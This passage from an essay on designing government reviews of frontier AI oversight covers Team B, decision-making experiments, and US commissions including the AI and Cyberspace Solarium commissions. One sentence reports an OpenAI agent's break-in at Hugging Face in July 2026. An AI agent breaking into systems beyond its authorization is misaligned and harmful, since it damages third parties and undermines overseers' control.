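Some of Team B's forecasts were specific enough to check. The team expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Hessing Cahn and John Prados, in *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment* (1993), put the real figure at 235.

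The team's reasoning about submarines was weaker still. The official estimate gave the Soviet Union little chance of becoming able to find American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B pointed out that the Soviet navy had spent heavily on research into new detection methods, yet nobody had seen a working system. It wrote that this absence was "difficult to understand" and might imply that some systems were already in use. An analyst who reasons this way can treat both a sighting and the lack of one as grounds for alarm. The team did add that nobody could forecast Soviet success with any assurance, and it objected mainly to the estimate putting the chance near zero. Still, no Soviet system that could track those submarines across the open ocean has come to light since.

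Even the praised technical work did not hold up especially well. The panel on missile accuracy believed that Soviet guidance instruments were better than officially estimated. In 1985 the CIA lowered its estimate of the accuracy of the SS-19, one of the main missiles in question. By the revised estimate, both sides had been too worried, even though their exchange was civil and well informed.

Garthoff concluded that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate were wrong, and he called the exercise "ill conceived". He was not a neutral judge, because he had served on the delegation that negotiated the first limits on Soviet and American missiles, an approach several of the team's members distrusted. However, the number of bombers can be checked without relying on his opinion.

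Team B's claims about Soviet intentions are much harder to judge. For *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), a Pentagon study, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull interviewed former Soviet officers and officials. They concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far the prospect of nuclear war deterred Soviet leaders. Soviet commanders did plan seriously for fighting such a war, as Team B had argued from their writings, but Team B wrongly treated military plans as good evidence of what the political leaders wanted. Pavel Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), also doubted that a Soviet advantage on paper would have brought political gains, because the outcome of an attack was very uncertain and American forces could still retaliate.

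### The argument over fairness

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought outside review of the estimates was legitimate and wanted it to continue. It objected mainly that the choice of members had "predetermined" Team B's conclusions. It also found that the team spent much of its effort attacking estimates from earlier years, although its agreed task was to write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.

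Gary Hart, a Democratic senator from Colorado, went further in a separate statement. He called the competition camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. He argued that the process already allowed dissent, because any agency could record its disagreement and the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than either the CIA or the State Department. He also thought the competition frightened analysts away from balanced judgments.

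Daniel Patrick Moynihan, another Democrat, offered the best defense. He argued that the board wanted to know why past estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. If anyone had run a similar exercise in 1962, he wrote, the right team would have been analysts who doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. He also argued that official committees seek consensus and grow comfortable with their own arguments, and that people who dislike an outside panel's findings will always call it biased.

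Moynihan was right that a challenger need not be representative, just as a defense lawyer need not also present the prosecution's case. But a trial has a judge, and the 1976 exercise had nobody in that role. Bush issued the final estimate and also supervised the people Team B was criticizing. The advisory board had started the complaint and helped choose the challengers. Cherne's rules provided for a panel of senior civilian and military readers, but it was to review the experiment after the estimate had gone out, so it could not have settled what the estimate said.

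Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator from Wyoming, objected that the committee refused to decide which side was correct. He argued that an estimate is good if it is accurate, and that the agencies had been wrong in the same direction for ten years. His objection is a difficult one for anyone who wants to judge only the procedure. But a government has to choose a procedure before it knows the answer, and in 1978 nobody could know how many bombers there would be in 1984. It can check in time whether the selection is fair and the referee is neutral.

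Two later accounts are more favorable to Team B than its reputation would suggest. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the Team B report with exposing mistakes that still affect American assessments of adversaries. A paper published by the Wilson Center places the exercise in a longer effort to reform the estimates, which had been under debate since 1960. Both points could be true even if the exercise was badly designed.

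The contest was also uneven, and better members would not have fixed that. The agencies' analysts had to give their best judgment and explain its uncertainties, while Team B was free to argue one side. One-sided arguments usually sound more certain than balanced reports. Another team, equally committed, could have argued that the agencies exaggerated the Soviet threat. The official analysts might then have helped to judge both cases.

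In one case, the dispute over submarines, Team B itself recommended a review by scientists of "indisputable neutrality". But it also proposed repeating the whole exercise, perhaps every second year, with the outsiders' report going directly to the president and two cabinet secretaries before other agencies could criticize it.

Bush tried a different approach in January 1977. His *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence* explained that a new estimate of Soviet objectives set out two general lines of argument and was meant to help readers understand the dispute, not to resolve it. This takes far less work than a contest between teams, but it leaves busy readers to judge the arguments alone.

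### George's conditions for a fair contest

Four years before Team B met, the political scientist Alexander George described the requirements of a fair contest in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). He began from the fact that a president's advisers will disagree and compete however they are organized. Some presidents suppress the disagreement, and others let officials settle it among themselves and give the president a single recommendation. Under multiple advocacy, the president instead manages the competition so that he hears well-prepared arguments for several options before he chooses.

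George thought this would work only if the advocates were roughly balanced in influence, access to information, expertise, analytical staff and bargaining skill. An agency with 200 analysts will usually beat one with five, whatever the merits of their positions.

Someone close to the president, whom George called the custodian, also has to look after the process. The custodian strengthens advocates who are short of staff or information, finds someone to argue for an important option that nobody supports, and arranges independent checks on assumptions that all the advocates share. George warned that an official who also promotes his own policy, or defends the president's policy in public, will find it hard to do this fairly. Finally, the advocates need enough time to answer one another.

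The Team B exercise fell short of all these conditions to some degree. The agencies had far more staff, while Team B had more prestige in meetings, and nobody corrected either imbalance. The schedule allowed for debate, but Team B's members worked part-time for twelve weeks and had little time to reconsider their views. The exercise also had no custodian who was independent of both sides.

Multiple advocacy takes up senior officials' time. It also requires the custodian to decide which options deserve resources, because giving every option a full staff can make a poor one look respectable. George based his argument on cases from diplomatic history, in which many things varied at once. Researchers in business schools and psychology departments have since tested parts of the idea under controlled conditions.

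### What the experiments found

Most of the experiments compare three ways of reaching a decision.

| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Members discuss a problem until everyone can accept one plan | Officials talk about licensing AI models until they agree on a version of it |
| Devil's advocacy | Someone attacks a plan without having to offer another | An official lists every reason why a licensing agency would fail |
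| Dialectical inquiry | Someone builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate | One official designs a licensing agency because she trusts the tests, and another designs liability rules because he does not |

Project Solarium was closest to dialectical inquiry. Team B was supposed to use that method too, but it spent so much effort on the faults of old estimates that it became more like devil's advocacy.

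Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986). They gave small groups of business students a company case and assigned each group a method. Groups that used either of the two conflict methods produced better recommendations and underlying assumptions than groups that sought consensus. Dialectical inquiry also brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and readier to accept the decision. When Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) ran a similar experiment with working managers, the conflict methods again led to better decisions than consensus.

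In *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), Charles Schwenk pooled the experimental results on both methods. Devil's advocacy did better than giving the decision-maker only one expert's plan. The results for dialectical inquiry were too mixed to support the same conclusion. In many of the studies, a single person read a plan and a written critique or counterplan, then made a judgment, with no live teams involved. This setup is artificial, but it resembles a president's position in that the person deciding wrote neither document.

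In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested whether it matters if a dissenter is sincere. They placed one dissenter in each of several small groups of students. In some groups the dissenter appeared to be sincere. In others the dissenter made the same arguments but had been told to play devil's advocate, and these groups were given one of three versions of what that person really believed. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than those with any of the three kinds of devil's advocate. People may think less hard about an objection if they believe the speaker is only playing a part.

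*Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports a similar result from a study of 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies. Groups of three tend to look for information that supports what they already prefer. Including a member who really preferred another option reduced that bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

A later experiment suggests that a dissenter can be useful even when wrong. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Each member knew different facts, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference almost never chose the best candidate. Groups that began with a disagreement did better even if no member was right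 at first, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively.

On this evidence, the organizers of the 1976 exercise were not wrong to choose people who believed the view they argued, and Team B could have been useful despite its errors. But the benefit in the 2006 experiment came from discussion, and the 1976 exercise included very little discussion of Soviet objectives.

These results should apply only partly to national strategy. A business case is a small set of documents that students can work through in an afternoon, and the experimenters either know the best answer or can ask judges to rate the answers. In the dispute over Soviet aims, the important facts were missing, and pooling information would not have supplied them. Unlike officials, students also have no budget to protect and no reason to leak the discussion to a newspaper. The finding most likely to carry over is that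 people who must build or answer a rival case notice assumptions that a friendly discussion leaves unexamined, since this depends more on how people reason than on the subject. Nobody knows how large the gain would be in a real government.

The lower satisfaction in the conflict groups probably carries over to government as well. It may matter more there, because an official who loses the argument may have to run the policy for years, while a student who dislikes the group's decision can forget it by the next class.

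## Time-limited commissions and how often governments follow them

Governments rarely hold contests between teams, but they often use time-limited commissions. These are temporary bodies that a law or an executive order sets up to study a question, report by a set date and dissolve. Congress alone has created more than 170 since 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026). The great majority study a policy problem or investigate an event, though a few only organize anniversaries. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) points out that neither Congress nor the executive branch has to act on a commission's recommendations, so the commission has to persuade them.

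### How a commission works

*Designing Congressional Commissions* (Straus, 2022) compares the laws behind 168 commissions that Congress created between 1989 and 2020, which ranged from 5 to 33 members. Usually the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate each choose some of the members, and sometimes the president or a cabinet secretary chooses others. Sharing the appointments gives more politicians a stake in the result, but one politician who is slow to choose can delay the commission's start.

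When Congress created the Veterans' Disability Benefits Commission in 2003, it set deadlines that added up to about 20 months. Members were to be appointed within 60 days and to hold their first meeting within 30 days of the appointment of a majority. The commission then had 15 months to report and another 60 days to close. Straus warns that appointing members, hiring staff and finding offices can take six months or more. Some commissions had less than six months in total, and others had three years. If the law fixes a calendar date for the report, any delay at the start leaves the commission less time to work.

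The White House issued its order on testing frontier models and its accord with the companies less than four months apart in 2026. A commission that spent twenty months studying either one could easily describe a scheme that had since changed.

Most of the laws that create these commissions require a majority of members for a quorum and set no special voting threshold for the final report, so a simple majority can usually approve it. Congress sometimes requires a larger majority. A commission on the future of Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, could recommend only what at least 11 of its 17 members approved.

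Commissions can usually ask federal agencies for information, but few can force anyone to provide it. Straus counted 12 since 1989 with the power to issue subpoenas, including the 9/11 Commission and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which studied cybersecurity. Legislators may hesitate to grant this power because unelected private citizens could misuse it. When they gave it to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which studied the 2008 crash, they required at least one member chosen by the minority party to agree to each subpoena. Lacking subpoena power would hamper a commission on frontier AI more than most, because AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models and a right to request documents from agencies does not cover it.

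A commission that reviews secret evidence needs members and staff with security clearances, and it may have to keep part of its report classified. Congress told a 1990s commission on the intelligence agencies to publish what it could and send the rest to the president and the intelligence committees as a classified annex. Commissions cost from a few hundred thousand dollars to more than $10 million, depending mainly on how many paid staff they have and how long they last. Most do not pay their members.

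The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) sets the rules on openness. It generally covers committees that the president or an agency sets up or uses and that have at least one member from outside the federal workforce, as Marchsteiner explains in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. These committees must announce their meetings in advance, open them to the public with some exceptions, and make their papers available. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* (2015), their membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view, and neither the appointing official nor any special interest may influence them improperly.

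Whether FACA applies to a commission that Congress creates depends partly on whether legislators or executive officials choose most of its members and partly on who receives its report. Congress often specifies in the founding law whether FACA applies. Straus found that Congress exempted some commissions from FACA but still required them to hold public hearings.

The act also sets no conflict-of-interest rules of its own for members, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act* by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies work. A criminal conflict-of-interest statute covers members who count as temporary government employees, but generally not those who represent an industry or another interest.

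### One report in place of rival cases

Commissions usually try to produce a single report that every member will sign, mainly because agreement gives them political credibility. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, argues that a commission's influence comes more from this credibility than from its expertise. When prominent Republicans and Democrats agree on a proposal, elected officials can take that as a sign that the proposal is sound and safe to support.

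The same incentive can hide the comparison a government needs. Suppose half the members of an AI commission want a regulator that can block a release, and the other half want voluntary testing. They can all sign a sentence calling for stronger evaluation before deployment. A reader of the report won't learn that they disagreed or what each side's best argument was. Straus sees this danger in rules that require a large majority, because members may then settle for general statements that few would dispute.

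The Solarium teams refused to merge their cases. In a commission, the members do the merging themselves before the decision-maker sees anything.

Commissions have good reason to avoid an open split. In a 2012 review of Tama's book by Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (*Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*), Erik Dahl cited Congress's Joint Inquiry into the September 11 attacks as an example of what doesn't work. Some of its members wrote harsh dissents, and its proposals attracted little public support. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission did worse. According to the Hoover Institution, a majority of its members refused even to meet the reporting deadline set by law.

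The law that creates a commission can protect disagreement without making the commission likely to collapse. Congress required a commission on accidents in human space flight to print any minority views in its report. A law creating a commission to choose among oversight strategies could go further and require it to publish the strongest case for each option it rejected. Members who dislike an option would probably argue for it less well than a team committed to it, but readers could at least see what the majority had rejected.

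### How often governments act on the advice

In the 1970s Thomas Wolanin traced the government's response to 99 commissions. According to Tama's summary, Congress or the executive branch acted on at least one important recommendation for roughly half of them. That is a generous test, because a commission with dozens of proposals counts even if the government acted on only one important proposal.

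*The Impact of National Security Commissions* (Tama, 2011) provides the most systematic evidence, covering all 51 commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. It includes only temporary, purely advisory panels with at least one private citizen as a member. This excludes the commissions on closing military bases, whose recommendations the president and Congress must accept or reject without changes. A later version of the data, *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (Tama, 2013), runs to January 2009.

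To measure influence, Tama checked whether the government adopted a commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 people, including commissioners, their staff and government officials, and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from one (no effect) to five (very large). The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

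Commissions had more influence if they followed a disaster or scandal, if the executive branch created them, or if they had a narrow mandate. A crisis makes the existing policy unpopular, so politicians want a proposal they can unite to support. Executive commissions tend to start sooner and have members who disagree less. A narrow question makes it easier for members to agree unanimously.

These results should discourage anyone who wants a commission to compare every strategy for overseeing frontier AI, because that is about as broad a mandate as Congress could write. The timing may be better, since an OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might count as a crisis in Tama's sense. But political attention fades quickly, and a commission with a 20-month timetable could report long after that.

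The scores are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. Loch Johnson, another of the reviewers in Holsti and colleagues' roundtable, pointed out that some rest on only two interviews and that the median number was six. He had been an aide on the Aspin-Brown Commission, which studied the intelligence agencies in 1995 and 1996, and he thought its score of 2.78 was too low. He credited it with several quiet improvements, such as better coordination of satellite surveillance. A commission on terrorism that reported in 2000 scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main recommendations over the next year and a half.

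Johnson had a personal interest in the ranking, but the oddity he found doesn't depend on one's opinion of Aspin-Brown. Tama replied that the officials he interviewed would have taken behind-the-scenes changes into account. That is a good reason to use interviews, but two or six are still too few, and people who served on a commission may well overrate it.

The more serious disagreement is over what counts as success. The political scientist Amy Zegart reviewed 12 major commissions and task forces that examined intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the September 11 attacks. Most reached much the same conclusions about the need to reorganize, and the government did little in response. Tama gives two reasons why his findings differ. Zegart asked whether agencies carried out the recommendations, while he asked only whether the government adopted them. The commissions she studied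 also worked in a decade without a major crisis to push politicians to act.

Tama's standard is fair to commissions, since they usually dissolve long before anyone can see how their ideas work out, but Zegart's is more useful to a government about to spend two years on one.

### The charge that commissions exist to delay

In 2004, Zegart sorted presidential commissions into three types. Some are meant to build public support for a president's plans, some to give officials new facts and ideas, and some to bring opposing interests to an agreement. Only the second type has much reason to compare options with an open mind. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (2020), a study of advisory committees, found that an administration relies on them more heavily at agencies where the career staff disagree with it, so political appointees may also be looking for advice that their own experts won't give.

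Skeptics think governments usually appoint time-limited commissions to put off a decision. When John McCain proposed a commission on the financial crisis during the 2008 presidential campaign, Barack Obama called the idea "the oldest Washington stunt in the book." Congress created one anyway the next year. Skeptics can also point to the Kerner Commission, which President Lyndon Johnson appointed after riots in Detroit in 1967. Its report on race and poverty sold more than two million copies, but The Wilson Quarterly (2011) found that it produced no significant changes in policy.

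Tama argues that commissions can be useful even though presidents often appoint them to relieve political pressure. His main example is the Robb-Silberman Commission. President George W. Bush created it in February 2004, after inspectors found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, largely to keep the failure from hurting his re-election campaign. In March 2005 the commission unanimously made 74 proposals. Bush told agency heads to report how they would carry out each one, and a White House adviser met them regularly to press the reluctant ones. Within a year the Federal Bureau of Investigation had a new national security branch and the Justice Department had a new national security division. Officials in both places told Tama that neither change would have happened without the commission's report.

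The case partly supports the skeptics too. Democrats wanted to know how the White House had handled the intelligence before the war, but Bush left that question, the most awkward one for him, out of the commission's mandate. The commission still changed how the agencies worked. A leader can therefore delay one question by asking for a serious answer to another, and readers can check for this in the terms of reference.

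Governments sometimes follow a commission's advice only after the harm it warned about has happened. In January 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission warned that a catastrophic terrorist attack on the United States was probable without major security reforms. President Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney declined a briefing on its recommendations. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman took up its proposal for a homeland security agency, and the commission's plan helped to shape the department that Congress created.

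### The 9/11 Commission

Congress created the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States (the 9/11 Commission) in 2002. Bush appointed its chairman, Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey. The commission had subpoena power, a full-time staff of about 75 and more than $10 million. Tama gives the average cost of a national security commission as $3 million, less than a third of that. All the members agreed to the final report, which appeared in July 2004 and became a bestseller. That December Congress adopted the commission's best-known proposal by creating the post of director of national intelligence.

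The commission should have struggled by Tama's rules, because Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate. He attributes its success to the scale of the attacks, the unusual unity of its members and their persistence in promoting their proposals. The members kept campaigning with private money after the commission dissolved. Harold Brown, who led the Aspin-Brown Commission after Les Aspin, told Tama that his group had never made a comparable push.

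Even so, the government followed the advice only in part. Congress gave the new intelligence director much less power over budgets and personnel than the commission had wanted, after the Defense Department complained that a strong civilian chief might neglect military operations. In December 2005 the former commissioners graded the government on their 41 recommendations, including one A-minus, 12 Ds and five Fs. In 2012 Glenn Hastedt, who reviewed Tama's book, described a privacy board that resulted from the recommendations as virtually invisible under Bush and Obama.

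The commission is also a poor model for comparing options. The idea of a single intelligence director goes back at least to a 1971 report, and Lee Hamilton, the commission's vice chairman, had publicly endorsed it before the commission started work. Tama agrees that most commission recommendations are old ideas, but he thinks a unanimous bipartisan report makes an idea respectable enough to pass. That helps when politicians already know roughly what they want but cannot agree to do it, and much less when they need to know which of several plans is best. Paul Pillar, a former CIA official, thought the commission's work was flawed and politicized, and its score of 4.61 for influence is not evidence that he was wrong.

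### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to review advances in AI and make recommendations to Congress and the president. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its 15 members included senior executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

The commission opened none of its full or working-group meetings to the public in its first year, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which sued in September 2019. EPIC sued under FACA and the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request existing records from federal agencies.

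The government asked the court to dismiss the claims for records, arguing that the commission was not an agency. Judge Trevor McFadden refused in December 2019 because Congress had placed the commission in the executive branch (*‘Secret’ Artificial Intelligence Commission Subject to FOIA*, Bloomberg Law, 2019). In June 2020 he ruled that the commission also had to meet in public under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, because its members were not federal employees (*AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open*, Bloomberg Law, 2020).

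EPIC (2020) reported that the first public plenary meeting would take place on July 20. By then the commission was almost two years old, and its final report was less than eight months away. Outsiders won the right to watch only after the members had spent much of their time forming their views. EPIC settled the case in July 2021. Congress could have avoided the lawsuit by stating in the founding law whether FACA applied.

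The commission's final report came out in March 2021. Its proposals included raising government spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and setting up a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House. Congress wrote a number of the smaller proposals into its annual defense acts, but two years after the report it had not created the council, and research spending was far below the target. Counting the proposals enacted would overstate the commission's influence, because the easy ones passed first.

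The commission advised the government to spend more on AI, and several of its members worked for companies that sold computing services to the government or hoped to. Critics can object to these ties by citing FACA's rule on balanced membership, but the act itself does not require a member to step aside when a recommendation would help his employer. Defenders can answer that in 2018 few people outside these companies had built AI systems on a large scale, so a commission without these members would have known less.

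The defense is reasonable for a commission on how the United States can stay ahead in AI, where the companies and the government want many of the same things. It is weaker for a commission on oversight, because the same executives would be judging rules for their own products, and their employers would gain from a weak option even if the country did not. An oversight commission could take evidence from company experts without giving them votes.

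### A private commission with no official client

Organizations outside government can also convene commissions. The Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, set up a Commission on AI that published its findings in 2026. The members studied innovation, talent, governance, supply chains, energy, and allies and partners. Their main conclusion was that no single action would secure American leadership in AI, and that the government needed to take many actions within one coherent approach. They also called for clear guardrails to earn public trust and for structured partnerships between government and companies on cybersecurity.

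Advocates of licensing, voluntary review and self-regulation could all agree with that conclusion, so it does little to help a government choose among them. The most concrete proposal is a national scorecard that would track American performance in all six areas. It could help a government judge a strategy after adopting it, but it was designed to measure competitiveness, not to compare systems of oversight.

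No official has to receive or answer the Atlantic Council's report. The National Security Commission on AI could not compel an answer either, but Congress had requested and paid for its advice. A private commission like the Atlantic Council's also has no subpoena power and no legal right to an agency's help. But it avoids most of the delay that comes with a founding law, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) does not require it to meet in public unless the president or an agency starts using it for advice.

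The Iraq Study Group of 2006 fell somewhere in between. The U.S. Institute of Peace set it up, and Congress then provided money and informally arranged the choice of its chairs, according to the Congressional Research Service. Neither Bush nor Congress adopted most of its main proposals. Senior officials in Obama's presidential campaign later told Tama that they had deliberately based Obama's plan for ending the Iraq war on the group's report. Hastedt thought Tama stretched his argument by counting this as influence. But a politician looking for a ready-made plan may take one from a report that the government of the day ignored.

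## Commissions that seat legislators and officials together

A cross-branch review involves Congress and the president from the start, because its members include serving legislators and executive officials. Most other commissions have to win over both after they finish their work. The leading recent US example of a cross-branch review is the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, named after Eisenhower's 1953 exercise. Congress created it in August 2018, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, to work out how the country should defend itself against serious cyberattacks. Senator Mark Warner likened his proposed AI commission to it in March 2026, as Rundle reported in *Senators Propose Federal AI Commission Days After Anthropic Ban* (2026).

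HSToday listed the commission's 14 members as two senators, two representatives, four executive officials and six private experts. Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, and Mike Gallagher, a Republican representative from Wisconsin, co-chaired it. *Government cybersecurity commission calls for international cooperation, resilience and retaliation*, co-written by the commission's research director, Benjamin Jensen, lists the executive members as deputies from the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and Justice and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. In practice, Christopher Wray, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), took the Justice Department's seat.

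An official on such a commission can warn it early about ideas his department would resist, and he would find it hard to complain later that he wasn't consulted. But he works for the president, so he may be reluctant to sign a report that criticizes the president's policy.

The commission published its report on March 11, 2020, about 19 months after Congress authorized it. HSToday reported that the members deliberated for 11 months, so getting started probably took most of the other eight.

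### Three task forces and a shared test

Congress asked the commission which strategy would protect the country from cyberattacks "of significant consequences", and what policies and laws that strategy would need. It also named three approaches, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2020) lists as deterrence, norms-based regimes and persistent engagement. Deterrence means persuading attackers that they will lose more than they gain from an attack. Under a norms-based regime, governments agree on limits and isolate those who break them. Persistent engagement is U.S. Cyber Command's term for continuously confronting rivals in cyberspace instead of waiting for an attack.

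The commission gave each of three task forces one approach to develop, but the approaches were not quite the ones Congress had named. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *CSC Final Report* (2020) lists them as follows: active disruption and imposing costs, denial and defense, and norms that encourage responsible behavior. Judging by these labels, the first task force had to combine persistent engagement with the threat of punishment, which is part of deterrence. If so, nobody was assigned to argue that persistent engagement should replace deterrence, as its supporters believed it should.

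The task forces spent five months on research and held more than 300 sessions with outsiders. At least 200 were with industry experts, compared with about 50 with federal, state and local officials and 25 with academics. Companies own most of the networks in question, so it made sense to hear from them often. But the commission was also considering what duties those companies should have, and the co-chairs promised to avoid "onerous and counterproductive regulations". An AI commission that divided its time the same way would hear mostly from the industry it was thinking of regulating.

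Each task force then wrote its own report, with a "theory of victory" that explained the main problem and how its approach would solve it. Red teams, outside groups that look for flaws in a plan, criticized each strategy in person and in writing. The task forces revised their work in response.

On October 25, 2019, the commission held a one-day event at Fort McNair in Washington with the National Defense University. The organizers had written scenarios in which cyberattacks hit the political institutions, armed forces, arms manufacturers, banks and infrastructure of a hypothetical country and its allies. Commissioners and red team members asked each task force how its strategy would deal with these crises. Afterwards the commissioners formally assessed each strategy and its recommendations, and the staff tabulated the results.

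In some ways this was a better test than the one in 1953. Every strategy was tested against hard scenarios, so a task force could not choose only the dangers that suited its argument. Outsiders had also criticized all three strategies before the commissioners judged them. The 1976 Team B exercise had no procedure as even-handed as these.

The commission had no equivalent of Eisenhower, though. Its members judged the contest and then had to write a report that most of them would support, which gave them a reason to find something good in every strategy. They explained their method without giving the results of their assessments. The report's ten appendices include draft bills, a glossary and a staff list, but not the task forces' reports. An outsider therefore has little way of knowing which strategy did best.

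### Merging the strategies

The commission recommended a strategy called layered cyber deterrence, which has a layer for each task force's approach.

| Task force's approach | Layer in the final strategy | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | Shape behavior | Diplomacy, police cooperation, sharing intelligence with allies |
| Denial and defense | Deny benefits | Securing critical infrastructure, planning how to restart the economy after an attack |
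| Active disruption and imposing costs | Impose costs | Disrupting hostile operations early, retaliating by military or other means |

The basic idea is to give attackers more to lose and less to gain, by several means at once. The commission gave priority to one layer, denial, which means making networks harder to attack and quicker to recover. It also adopted "defend forward", a Defense Department concept that involves watching and disrupting hostile operations before they do harm, and extended it to tools such as diplomacy and financial regulation.

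Joshua Rovner argued in *Did the Cyberspace Solarium Commission Live Up to its Name?* (2020) that the commission had avoided the choice it was supposed to make. Rovner, a political scientist at American University, had worked for the commission as a contributing expert. He called the report a "laundry list" and could not tell what, if anything, the commission had rejected.

Rovner thought the commission had also contradicted itself. Supporters of persistent engagement favor it because they think deterrence does not work in cyberspace, where rivals are in constant contact. The commission endorsed persistent engagement operations but described them as a form of deterrence. Most hostile activity online is crime, propaganda or spying, and Rovner thought deterrence theory did not apply to these. He thought threats of retaliation made sense for preventing damaging attacks on critical infrastructure,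 but would become less effective there if the commission extended deterrence to everything else.

Rovner also pointed out that the 1953 task forces had to attach a budget to every proposal, because Eisenhower's government assumed money was limited. The commission, by contrast, wanted to spend more and do more. A strategy that combines the wishes of three teams is much easier to agree on if nobody has to say what it will replace.

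By the commission's own account, three task forces developed separate strategies and defended them at the same event, so Rovner overstated when he wrote that it quickly dropped the competition between rival task forces. He was right about the result, though. The commission could have held a real contest and still let its members' need to agree decide the outcome.

The commission's report came out a week before Rovner's article, but it suggests a response to it, which is that governments can use these approaches together. A government can help a water company secure its pumps, impose sanctions on the people who attacked it and negotiate limits with other countries, all in the same month. The approaches can also support one another. The commission complained that existing norms went largely unenforced, and a government that can punish violations has a better chance of getting others to respect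 them.

The commissioners also thought the country had plenty of advice but had acted on too little of it. In 1996 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, complained that its studies had made similar recommendations three years in a row. If experts have broadly agreed for decades, developing a program that Congress will pass may be more useful than comparing theories again.

This reply is convincing for the defensive measures, which the commission put first and which do not conflict with the other two approaches. It is less convincing for persistent engagement and norms, because a country that constantly operates in its rivals' networks will find it harder to persuade them to show restraint in its own.

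The commission deadlocked over encryption, a clearer case of options that cannot be combined. Its members considered whether companies should be free to encrypt devices as strongly as possible or should have to keep a way in for investigators with legal authority. King and Gallagher admitted that "the best we could do was provide a common statement of principles". The FBI, whose director was a member, had pressed for access for years, which may help explain the deadlock.

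An AI commission organized like this one could get stuck in the same way over whether a regulator may block a model's release.

### Turning recommendations into law

The commission was much better at getting proposals enacted than at choosing between them. King and Gallagher wanted a report that Congress could act on quickly, so they included an appendix of draft bills. Drafting a bill forces a commission to settle details that a recommendation can leave vague, such as who appoints a new official and whether the official can change other agencies' budgets. It also saves work for legislators who like the idea but have no staff to draft it.

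Commissioners who served in Congress could then sponsor the bills themselves. The commission had proposed a national cyber director, confirmed by the Senate, to coordinate cybersecurity policy from the White House. In June 2020 James Langevin, a Democratic representative and commissioner, introduced a bill to create the post, and Gallagher cosponsored it.

Congress then put the proposal into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021. Congress has passed a defense act every year for about six decades, so a proposal attached to one does not need its own floor time. The act can also pass despite opposition that would stop a smaller bill. President Trump vetoed the 2021 act over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021. Chris Inglis, one of the private experts on the commission, became the first national cyber director later that year.

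Having four legislators as members did not help the commission when its proposals required Congress itself to change. The commission wanted each chamber to have a single committee on cybersecurity, but the existing committees would have had to give up some of their authority, and Congress never created the new ones. Congress also declined to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on technical questions until 1995.

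It is hard to say how much the Solarium commission's mix of legislators and officials contributed to its successes. The National Security Commission on AI had no serving legislators, and Congress still put several of its proposals into defense acts. The Solarium commission's record may be due largely to its draft legislative text and the annual defense bill that could carry it. The armed services committees write that bill, so it suits some subjects better than others. A plan to license commercial AI models would fall largely to other committees, whose leaders could object to including it in the defense bill.

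### Who keeps score, and what counts

In the 2021 defense act, Congress also told the commission to report annually on how far the government had carried out its recommendations. The commission closed as a government body late that year. It continued as a non-profit called CSC 2.0, funded mainly by a think tank, according to CPO Magazine's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission*. The think tank, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, also houses the project, according to Decipher's *US Facing 'Unprecedented Setback' in Cyber Policy Priorities* (2025).

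Ma and Montgomery (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, gave these yearly figures for the 82 recommendations of March 2020.

| Status | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 22% | 30.5% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.4% |
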